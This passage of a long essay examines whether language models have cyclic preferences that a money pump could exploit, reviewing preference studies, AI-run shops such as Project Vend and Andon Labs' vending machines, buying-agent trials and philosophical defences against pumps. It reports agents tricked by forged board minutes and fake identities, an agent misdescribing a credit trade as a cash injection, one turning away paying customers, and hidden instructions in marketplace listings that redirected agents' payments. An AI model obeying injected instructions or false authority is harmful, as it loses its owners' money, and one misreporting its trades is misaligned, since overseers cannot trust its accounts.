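The first standard is hard to meet because seven principles make 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them makes the whole set fail. A model choosing at random would pass about once in 400 sets, so 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. But few models applied their rankings firmly, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard. A set can also fit a single ranking and still fail the mixture test, as the choices of Bob's adviser did.

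Reversing the order of presentation changed a model's ranking or its violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases, which covered six levels of severity for each model. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across its 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking and passed the mixture test. All four ranked physical care highest and loyalty lowest, as did most people in an earlier study. Yet none of Gemini's 12 sets passed the mixture test individually. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Someone trying to exploit a model would deal with it in one particular situation, so the individual sets are a better guide to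 whether the attempt could succeed.

All five models ran without reasoning because the method requires the probabilities of an immediate answer. Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that some of the models might have been more consistent if they had reasoned before answering.

### Investment portfolios

Models do much better when the options are simple and numerical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. When a model preferred *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, they checked whether it also preferred *a* to *c*. Eleven models did so at least 95.7% of the time, and four of them always did. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

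There were so few cycles because the models' preferences closely followed a single score, and an agent that always picks the option with the higher score cannot have a preference cycle. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. With β at 0.004, a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation scores 4.5, and one with 12% and 20% scores 9.8. For the seven models whose internal numbers they could inspect, differences in this score explained at least 88% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over another.

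The same models were sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. When the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one over the other. Gemma 4's average score corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a factor of about 1.2.

Such changes usually altered the strength of the model's preference without changing which portfolio it preferred. An exploiter who showed and hid a third option, as in the pump that might work on the frogs, would therefore need two portfolios between which the model had almost no preference.

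A model's tendency to favour the option in a particular position might be easier to exploit than a preference cycle. A trader could put the replacement portfolio in that position every time and charge a small fee for each swap. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. But they averaged over both orders of the portfolios before checking this, so the result doesn't show whether a model would refuse a slightly worse portfolio in its favoured position.

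### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they count as a failure:

| Study | Options | Order of the options | What counts as a failure | How often models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | Averaged | A cycle among three outcomes | Under 1% in the largest models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven versions of one outcome against a fixed alternative | Averaged | Any dip as the versions improve | 40.5% on average |
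| Wasson and colleagues | Seven kinds of moral violation | Tested separately | Any cycle among 35 groups of three | 40% of sets |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios with two numbers | Averaged | A third choice that contradicts the first two | 0–4.3% in eleven models, 14.3% in one |

The two studies' figures of 1% and 40% don't describe comparable cases, and much of the difference between them is arithmetic. If each group of three principles had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of Wasson and colleagues' sets would contain at least one, close to the 40% they found. Cycles probably cluster because the groups share pairs, so the rate per group is likely to be higher than this comparison suggests. Even in its averaged choices, Llama 4 had cycles in 11 of the 35 groups.

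How often a model's preferences form cycles also depends on what it is comparing. A model can turn two numbers into a score, but there is no obvious formula for weighing disloyalty against unfairness. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of several long answers to a question was best, and reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o had no cycles in Buchanan and Foster's test. A model can be transitive about one kind of thing and cyclic about another, like the worms that chose consistently between foods but not between smells.

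Researchers also disagree partly because they treat noise differently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent answers, and rejected this for every combination of model and dataset. The test used strong stochastic transitivity, which is more demanding than Tversky's criterion. Under this condition, a model that picks *x* over *y* 80% of the time and *y* over *z* 70% of the time must pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. A model that does so only 75% of the time violates the condition, even though its majority choices contain no cycle. Even Mazeika and colleagues' utility scale can violate it when some outcomes have much larger variances than others. The result is therefore good evidence against the simplest models of noise, but weak evidence that preferences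 are cyclic.

### Preferences that did not act as incentives

A money pump can exploit an agent only if the agent acts on its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do. The utility scales they fitted for seven models correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome was high on the model's own scale in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was at stake in each.

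The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome produced no significant improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help. Telling them directly how important it was to do well produced a significant improvement in one of 25 combinations. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the sponsor.

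This weakens the idea that a high position on a utility scale means that a model wants something and will work for it. It is weaker evidence about money pumps, because a pump only requires the model to accept a trade, which is more like making a choice than trying harder at an essay. Preferences seem to carry over to some other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations.

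### Asking a model to remove its cycles

Some people correct a cycle when they notice it, and a model might do the same. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested this with Dominion, a deck-building card game. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have from every possible pair in each set. Both models understood the game well enough to almost always choose correctly when one card was strictly better. GPT-4's preferences had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

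The researchers then showed each model a cycle in its own preferences and asked whether it wanted to change them. GPT-4 chose to remove the cycle every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers worded the question three ways and, for each wording, asked both whether to keep the cycle and whether to remove it, so GPT-4 can't have been agreeing with whatever the question proposed.

However, Lucassen and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4 chose differently after saying that it would remove a cycle. The conversation didn't alter the underlying model, so someone who asked about the same cards in a new conversation might well have found the same cycle.

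### Whether anyone has pumped a model

According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' intransitive preferences were "directly exploitable" with money pumps. Andrews doesn't say whether the team traded a model around a full cycle, which would be at least one case of exploitation, or worked out the trades from its answers, which would show only that a loss was possible.

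None of the other researchers discussed here offered a model a series of trades around a cycle. Nor did any of them both find a cycle and measure how much the model would pay for each swap in it, so we can't calculate how much it could have lost. Some of the utility scales include sums of money, but they don't help with this because a fitted scale is transitive by construction, even when the answers it was fitted to are not.

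Related work on inconsistent beliefs, rather than preference cycles, also concerns possible losses. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a search for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in the probabilities that AI agents state. If an agent gives an event a 60% chance under one description and a 50% chance under another, someone could sell it a $1 bet on the event for 60 cents and buy the bet back for 50 cents. The agent would lose 10 cents whether or not the event happened.

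*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* claims that any system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences, and so can be money-pumped. Even if this is right, the cycles could be rare, or it might be impossible to find one involving goods that the model can actually trade. Four of the models that chose between portfolios had no cycles in the cases Buchanan and Foster tested.

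The experiments are also somewhat out of date. Their newest models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. Andrews cites another study in which models widely violated the axioms of expected utility but did substantially better when they reasoned more. Newer models that reason before buying anything may therefore have fewer cycles than the ones Wasson and colleagues tested.

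Any cycles that remain could be unusually easy to exploit repeatedly. Unlike a person, a model without memory between conversations would not remember losing money to a trader in an earlier one. The trader could also easily look for cycles by asking a copy of the model thousands of questions before offering any trades. And since many customers may rely on the same model, the trader might be able to use a single cycle to exploit all of them.

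## AI shopkeepers and buying agents that lost money

AI agents have lost real money to people who exploited them, and the best-documented losses come from small shops. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging platform Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that helped run the trial, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

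Claudius lost money. Anthropic showed the result only as a chart and left the starting balance out of the instructions it published. Claudius's balance fell most steeply because of metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without researching costs, bought a lot of cubes, and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also got discounts just by asking. Claudius gave out many discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would stop offering discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so it learned more slowly than the people in Chu and Chu's laboratory money pump.

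Customers repeatedly exploited the same weakness in the agent to get discounts. But they kept what they bought, so the shop never got back the goods it started with. Suppose Claudius paid $80 for a cube and sold it for $60. To turn this into a money pump, the customer would have had to sell the cube back for $80 and buy it again for $60. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tried this.

A shopkeeper who knowingly made both of those trades would seem to have a preference cycle, preferring $60 to the cube, the cube to $80, and $80 to $60. Claudius more likely didn't know what the cubes cost when it named a price. Anthropic suspects that it gave discounts because training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. An agent that cares more about pleasing customers than about profit can have transitive preferences and still give away its stock.

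### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic later replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, according to its second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers with a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

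This improvement is some evidence that missing information had caused the losses on cubes. An agent with a preference cycle could have sold at a loss even after seeing the cost. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

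Staff could still manipulate the new version. One of them convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for its manager. Claudius then mistakenly announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Other staff tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

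### The newsroom

Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test both versions over three weeks in late 2025. In an article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern reported that the first version followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but became less strict once nearly 70 journalists could. One sent more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually declared a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

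For a while, the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, refused to cut prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged minutes of a meeting in which the board suspended "all for-profit vending activities". Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The journalists had fooled two versions of the shop with false claims of authority. Neither case requires a preference cycle, since a shopkeeper with transitive preferences would also stop charging if it believed the board had told it to. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, filled up with conversation. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

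### Credits that paid for themselves

The closest thing to a money pump in these shops happened at one of the seven AI-run vending machines covered by Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, and offered a customer $50 in store credit at that price. Another customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of these credits:

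| Step | Ben's bill | How he pays | Credit he holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 1,000 credits worth $50 each | $1,000 | Not yet paid | $50,000 |
| Settles the bill | | $1,000 of the new credit | $49,000 |
| Settles his other happy hour orders | $13 | $13 of credit | $48,987 |

Ben paid nothing and ended up with almost $49,000 to spend. If the agent had kept accepting such trades, Ben could have used another $1,000 of credit to buy $50,000 more, and so on.

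These trades could come from a preference cycle. The agent preferred having $1 and owing $50 of goods to having and owing nothing. It then accepted $1 of that credit as if it were cash, which left it owing $49 of goods with nothing in return. If it would have refused to give away $49 of credit for free, its preferences formed a cycle.

But the agent doesn't seem to have understood what it was agreeing to. It first thought Ben wanted $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Afterwards it told Andon Labs that he had invested $1,000, a "major cash injection", although it had let him pay with credit. It had also promised another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that the happy hour orders would cost about $493,000 to fulfil, against $40 of revenue. When someone questioned whether the shop could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders from the happy hour. The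 shop could therefore have lost $49,000 to Ben, but he doesn't appear to have collected it.

Across all seven machines, the agents had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs.

### Shops that lost money by themselves

Later AI-run businesses have mostly lost money in more ordinary ways. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Its purchases included tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that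 by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

An Andon Labs staff member suggested that Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by selling the café the same gloves again and again. This would rely on the agent's poor memory and wouldn't require a preference cycle.

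A San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based agent, also lost money. Its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 after about five months, according to a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter blamed unappealing stock and the cost of running the model, and did not describe any customers tricking Luna.

Newer models have also struggled. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs gave three of them $1,000 for each of five online businesses and left them alone for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives these results:

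| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Claude earned $698 from sales but spent heavily on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money, mainly because it was the least active, and it even turned away paying customers. Three days is a short time to make a new business profitable, so these losses are weak evidence of whether the models would be easy to exploit.

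Models can do much better in simulations. In a 500-day company simulation, three of fourteen models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. Claude Fable 5 finished with $47 million. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that would be more informative about exploitation, because a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and some suppliers are adversarial. A high score would suggest that a model can avoid bad deals, but the tricks in the test may not resemble the ones people would try.

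### AI agents that buy

Buying agents can lose their owner's money by paying too much or by choosing the wrong thing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this with simulated customers and businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and would value a suitable order at twice its average price. If the dish usually cost $10, a customer who paid $10 would be $10 better off if the restaurant had outdoor seating and $10 worse off if it didn't, because an unsuitable order was worth nothing to them.

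Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the buyers by inventing awards or reviews, or by warning of food poisoning at their competitors. Others hid instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, these instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. All the tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but an agent that stops at the first one will miss a better one that arrives later. This may help explain why customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from three to 100.

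An agent that takes the first offer will choose between A and B according to which arrives first. Its choices look inconsistent, but it would be hard to money-pump because it stops after one purchase. Bansal and colleagues' agents also didn't trade repeatedly and learn from the results, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could have exploited them again.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget in December 2025 and let Claude buy and sell real belongings for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, probably because a short interview hadn't covered everything he owned.

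Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the average price was about $20. Haiku's users didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05.

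*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people face significant losses when their agents negotiate against stronger ones. Being worse at bargaining is enough to explain such losses, since a buyer can rank every item and price consistently and still pay $24 when the seller would have taken $19.

None of these trials tested consumer agents that spend their users' money, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, so we can't learn from them how often those agents lose money or why.

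### Copies and fixes

An AI agent will often answer as many questions as someone asks. A human shopkeeper would probably have stopped replying long before the journalist's 140th message about the Soviet Union. Another AI could also ask the questions, which would take very little effort. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions one competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. It also says that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, so many counterparties could learn about the same weakness.

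Copies of one model can share that weakness, which makes searching for it more worthwhile. In the first section's example, spending $20 to find a cycle lost money because one agent yielded only $6, but four copies with the same cycle would yield $24. Copies with different instructions may behave differently, but Anthropic says that Seymour, despite having a different role in its shop, shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

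On the other hand, a developer can fix every copy at once, whereas people usually have to learn from their own mistakes or be warned. Andon Labs' agents used to see only customers' names on Slack. Someone copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to approve purchases. Giving the agents a reliable way to identify customers would protect all of them from this trick, even if none had learned from it.

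Such fixes may stop only one kind of exploitation. Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Developers are also unlikely to fix losses that nobody notices, like the few extra dollars Haiku paid in Project Deal.

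## How an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid being pumped

Anthropic cut its shop's losses partly by changing how the agent handled requests, for example by making it check costs before quoting a price. An agent with cyclic preferences might similarly avoid losing money by changing how it responds to offers, while keeping those preferences. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and have devised money pumps that still work against some of them. They also disagree about whether an agent that avoids losses this way is still irrational.

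The agent from the first section holds C and $10, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. An exploiter plans to offer it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, which would leave it with C and $7.

### Looking ahead

In its simplest form, the pump works only if the agent doesn't see what is coming. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who does see it can refuse to go on, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), makes this idea precise using backward induction, in which an agent works out its last choice first. Suppose the agent knows the exploiter's whole plan, and knows that the offers will stop as soon as it refuses one:

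- At the third offer, it would hold A and $8. It would pay $1 for C and end up with C and $7.
- At the second offer, it would hold B and $9. Accepting would lead to C and $7. It prefers B to C and would also have more money, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting leads to B and $9, and refusing leaves it with C and $10. It thinks B is worth the extra $1, so it accepts.

The agent pays $1 for something it wanted, then stops trading. Rabinowicz shows that in any series like this, an agent that reasons this way stops before completing the cycle, however long the cycle is. It also never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

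### An exploiter who keeps asking

Rabinowicz also found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. The exploiter makes three offers whatever the agent does, and if the agent refuses a swap, the exploiter offers the same swap again next time. Refusing no longer ends the series. It only reduces the number of swaps:

| Swaps made | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | C and $10 |
| 1 | B and $9 |
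| 2 | A and $8 |
| 3 | C and $7 |

This agent prefers each row to the one above it, so it will accept the last offer whatever it has done before. It should therefore accept the second offer too, because refusing would mean finishing with one fewer swap, which it likes less. The same is true of the first offer. The agent makes all three swaps and ends up with C and $7, even though it foresaw this outcome.

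This reasoning assumes that the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Suppose it instead expects that, after accepting the first offer, it would mistakenly refuse the other two and end up with B and $9. Refusing the first offer would lead, through sensible choices, to A and $8, which it prefers. So it refuses the first offer and never gets back to C. A rational agent can still expect this, because it would make the later mistakes only if it had already made one.

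### Paying to be left alone

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by putting the payment first. Here is their pump adapted to the same agent, which again starts with C and $10:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep C and hear no more offers | C and $9 | Offer 2, then A and $10 | Accept |
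| 2. Swap C for A, free | A and $10 | Offer 3, then B and $10 | Accept |
| 3. Swap C for B, free | B and $10 | C and $10 | Accept |

The agent reasons backward from the bottom row. At offer 3, it would take B. Its choice at offer 2 is therefore between A and B, and it would take A, even though it likes A less than the C it already has. Its choice at offer 1 is then between C with $9 and A with $10, so it pays the dollar. It could keep both C and the $10 by refusing all three offers, but it knows it would accept offer 2.

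This agent only has to trust that it will choose rationally if its earlier choices were rational. Suppose it could reach offer 3 without making a mistake. It would take B there, so refusing A at offer 2 would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose it could reach offer 2 without making a mistake. It would take A there, so refusing to pay at offer 1 would have been a mistake, again a contradiction. The only rational choice at offer 1 is therefore to pay. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* describes another series of choices in which foresight doesn't protect the agent, without relying on the disputed assumption.

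An exploiter can take more money with a longer series of offers. Adding three offers at the start, each priced $1 higher than the original three, would raise the first payment to $2, so 30 offers would be enough to take all $10. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer. The exploiter never has to make the later offers, but the agent has to believe that the exploiter would make them.

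A short-sighted agent is safe from this pump because it will take B for free rather than pay a dollar to keep C or to swap it for A.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents should be resolute, which means adopting a plan and following it even when they would otherwise choose differently. Suppose the agent facing the original three offers plans to swap twice and keep A and $8. When the third offer arrives, the agent prefers C and $7, so it will abandon the plan unless it is resolute. A resolute agent keeps A and refuses the third offer, however often it is repeated.

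An agent with cyclic preferences may have trouble choosing a plan, because for any outcome it aims for, there is another it would prefer. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from the whole set of options, and vicious if it can't. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no justified plan to follow.

McClennen rejects an assumption called decision-tree separability, which says that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Gustafsson defends the assumption by asking how a resolute agent would keep to its plan, and finds problems with six possible answers:

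- It might follow the plan against its own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about.
- It might change its preferences to fit the plan, as McClennen suggests, so that by the third offer it prefers A to C. But then it saves its money by giving up the cycle, and Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money pump argument.
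- It might become unable to depart from the plan, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Tying itself down would then be an extra option at the start, and it might cost too much to be worthwhile.
- It might have a separate, higher-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that its ordinary preferences should already include this.
- It might include in its ordinary preferences a wish to keep to its plans or avoid being pumped. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because by the third offer the chance to keep C and $10 has gone, which makes it a sunk cost.
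- It might keep to the plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help because at the third offer it does prefer to depart.

Most of these replies concern whether the agent is rational, but don't show that it would lose money. An agent that overrides its preference at the third offer still has A and $8, regardless of Gustafsson's view of its reasons. Rabinowicz treats resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have in varying degrees and can improve with training. He thinks it is useful, but he also thinks a rational person may lack it.

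### Remembering what it gave up

An agent could also follow a history rule, such as never accepting anything it likes less than something it used to have. In the original series, it would swap C for B but then refuse A, because it prefers C, which it started with. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even the pumps designed for agents with foresight assume decision-tree separability, which history rules violate. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs applies here too, since the agent refuses A, which it prefers to B, because of a C it can no longer get.

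The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more forward-looking rule called self-regulation. If it can, the agent avoids any option that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have chosen from all those available at the start. It would never choose C and $9 when it could have C and $10, so it refuses to pay the exploiter to go away.

Gustafsson designed another pump to defeat self-regulation. Suppose the agent has $10 and a ticket with equal chances of winning A, B or C. The exploiter offers to go away for 50 cents. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer, for $1, to swap the prize for the one the agent prefers to it. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing leaves it with equal chances of A, B and C, plus $9. Paying the 50 cents leaves it with the same chances and $9.50. It wouldn't have chosen either result if it could have kept the ticket and $10, so self-regulation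 rules out neither, and the agent pays the 50 cents. A short-sighted agent would refuse and then pay $1 for the swap.

### Refusing to deal

The agent can also refuse to trade with anyone it suspects of exploiting it. It keeps C and $10, but it misses out on swaps it would have liked, including any from honest traders it wrongly suspects. In 1988, the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested a similar defence against a series of bets, in which the agent refuses the early bets so that the exploiter has no reason to offer the last one. As with the swaps, this fails if the exploiter makes the last offer anyway.

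The pumps that work even on an agent with foresight require that the agent can't leave for free. It can only refuse each offer as it comes or pay to end the series. A person, though, can usually hang up the phone or walk out of the shop. If the agent could permanently end the pay-first series for free, it would do so and keep C and $10.

This table shows where each way of deciding would leave the agent after the three main pumps:

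| How the agent decides | Offers stop after a refusal | Offers repeat after a refusal | Payment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone | C, $7 | C, $7 | B, $10 |
| Reasons backwards | B, $9 | C, $7 | C, $9 |
| Keeps to a plan to get A | A, $8 | A, $8 | A, $10 |
| Follows the history rule | B, $9 | B, $9 | B, $10 |
| Refuses everything | C, $10 | C, $10 | C, $10 |

An agent that looks ahead avoids the simplest money pump but loses a dollar in the pay-first pump. An exploiter therefore needs to know how the agent makes decisions as well as what it prefers.

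### Whether the cycle is irrational

An agent that keeps its money might still be irrational, and an agent that loses it might not be. Gustafsson's argument is about irrationality, and it needs several assumptions that other philosophers reject:

| Assumption | What it means in the pay-first pump | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | At offer 3, the agent should ignore any earlier plan | McClennen |
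| Being pumped doesn't change the outcome | C and $9 is the same result whether or not the agent could have kept the dollar | Schick |
| Backward induction | At offer 1, the agent should compare only the results it expects to get | Ahmed |
| Knowingly paying for what you could keep for free is irrational | Paying the dollar shows that something is wrong with the agent | Levi |
| Unlikely situations count | The agent is irrational even if nobody will ever make these offers | Richard Pettigrew |

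In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), Levi argued that money pump arguments fail to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz explains Levi's reasoning in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. At the first offer, the agent can't choose to refuse all three offers, because it can only predict what it will do later. So it never picks an option that is worse than another available at that moment. Levi compared the money the agent loses to a tax on its preferences, and being taxed doesn't make someone irrational.

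Rabinowicz replies that even an agent that could settle the whole series in advance would lose money if it dealt with the offers one at a time. He concludes that pumps exploit agents that decide piecemeal. In his example, a married couple shares its money. The wife prefers B to C and C to A, and the husband prefers A to B. The wife pays to swap C for B, the husband pays to swap B for A, and the wife pays to swap A for C. The couple is back with C and has paid three times, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. On this view, a money pump argument gives people a practical reason to avoid cycles if they want to make decisions one at a time, but it doesn't prove that cycles are irrational.

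Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations they happen to face. He says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The argument could therefore be sound even if nobody had ever lost money to a money pump, and evidence about real losses can't establish whether it is.

In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden set out formally what these arguments can establish. An agent could make itself invulnerable by never trading, so they add a requirement called maximal opportunism. They show that the inconsistent but invulnerable behaviour mentioned in the first section can also meet this requirement. They need two further conditions, along with maximal opportunism, to derive a consistent ranking.

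### Whether a pump needs more than one choice

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the series of trades was unnecessary. The department head could offer Mr. S. all three posts at once, and whichever he chose, he would prefer another. If this shows that he is irrational, foresight and resolute choice can't help him, because there is no later offer to foresee or resist.

Piper (2014) objects in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice can't show that preferences are cyclic. If Mr. S. chooses only once, the post he picks is the one he most prefers. To have a cycle, he must have made other choices earlier, so his choices are spread over time.

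This objection assumes that people's preferences are whatever their choices reveal. Piper attributes this view to Davidson and colleagues, and says Gustafsson would need another account of preference if he rejects it. In his later book, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way when comparing them. On that account, Mr. S. could have all three preferences before he chooses anything. Levy instead argues that the single-choice version faces objections parallel to those against the original. Whoever is right about rationality, Mr. S. loses no money just by choosing a post, so the single choice doesn't show that a cycle would cost him anything.

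### What people do

Gustafsson cites the review by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that people don't let others pump them continuously. But the laboratory trades in that review provide little evidence about whether people use the strategies described here, since participants in at least two of the experiments couldn't refuse a trade. Those who stopped losing money did so by changing their prices, which is closer to revising their preferences than to keeping cyclic preferences while avoiding being pumped.

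A better test would find people with stable cyclic preferences, describe the whole series of offers to them in advance, and let them refuse. In the pay-first series, people who paid the dollar would probably be reasoning backwards. People who refused to pay and took B could be short-sighted or following a history rule. An exploiter could then tell which by repeating refused offers, because only the short-sighted people would complete the cycle.

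## What the evidence means for the claim that capable AI will maximise expected utility

An agent can escape some money pumps without giving up its preference cycle. Some AI researchers have nevertheless argued that capable AI systems will lose their cycles, and every other departure from expected utility theory, because such departures are expensive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system will maximise expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it "lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used the money pump to argue for much the same conclusion. The coherence argument, as people call it, runs roughly as follows:

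1. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone can exploit it.
2. Exploitation is costly.
3. Capable agents, or the people who develop them, remove costly flaws.
4. Capable AI will therefore maximise expected utility.

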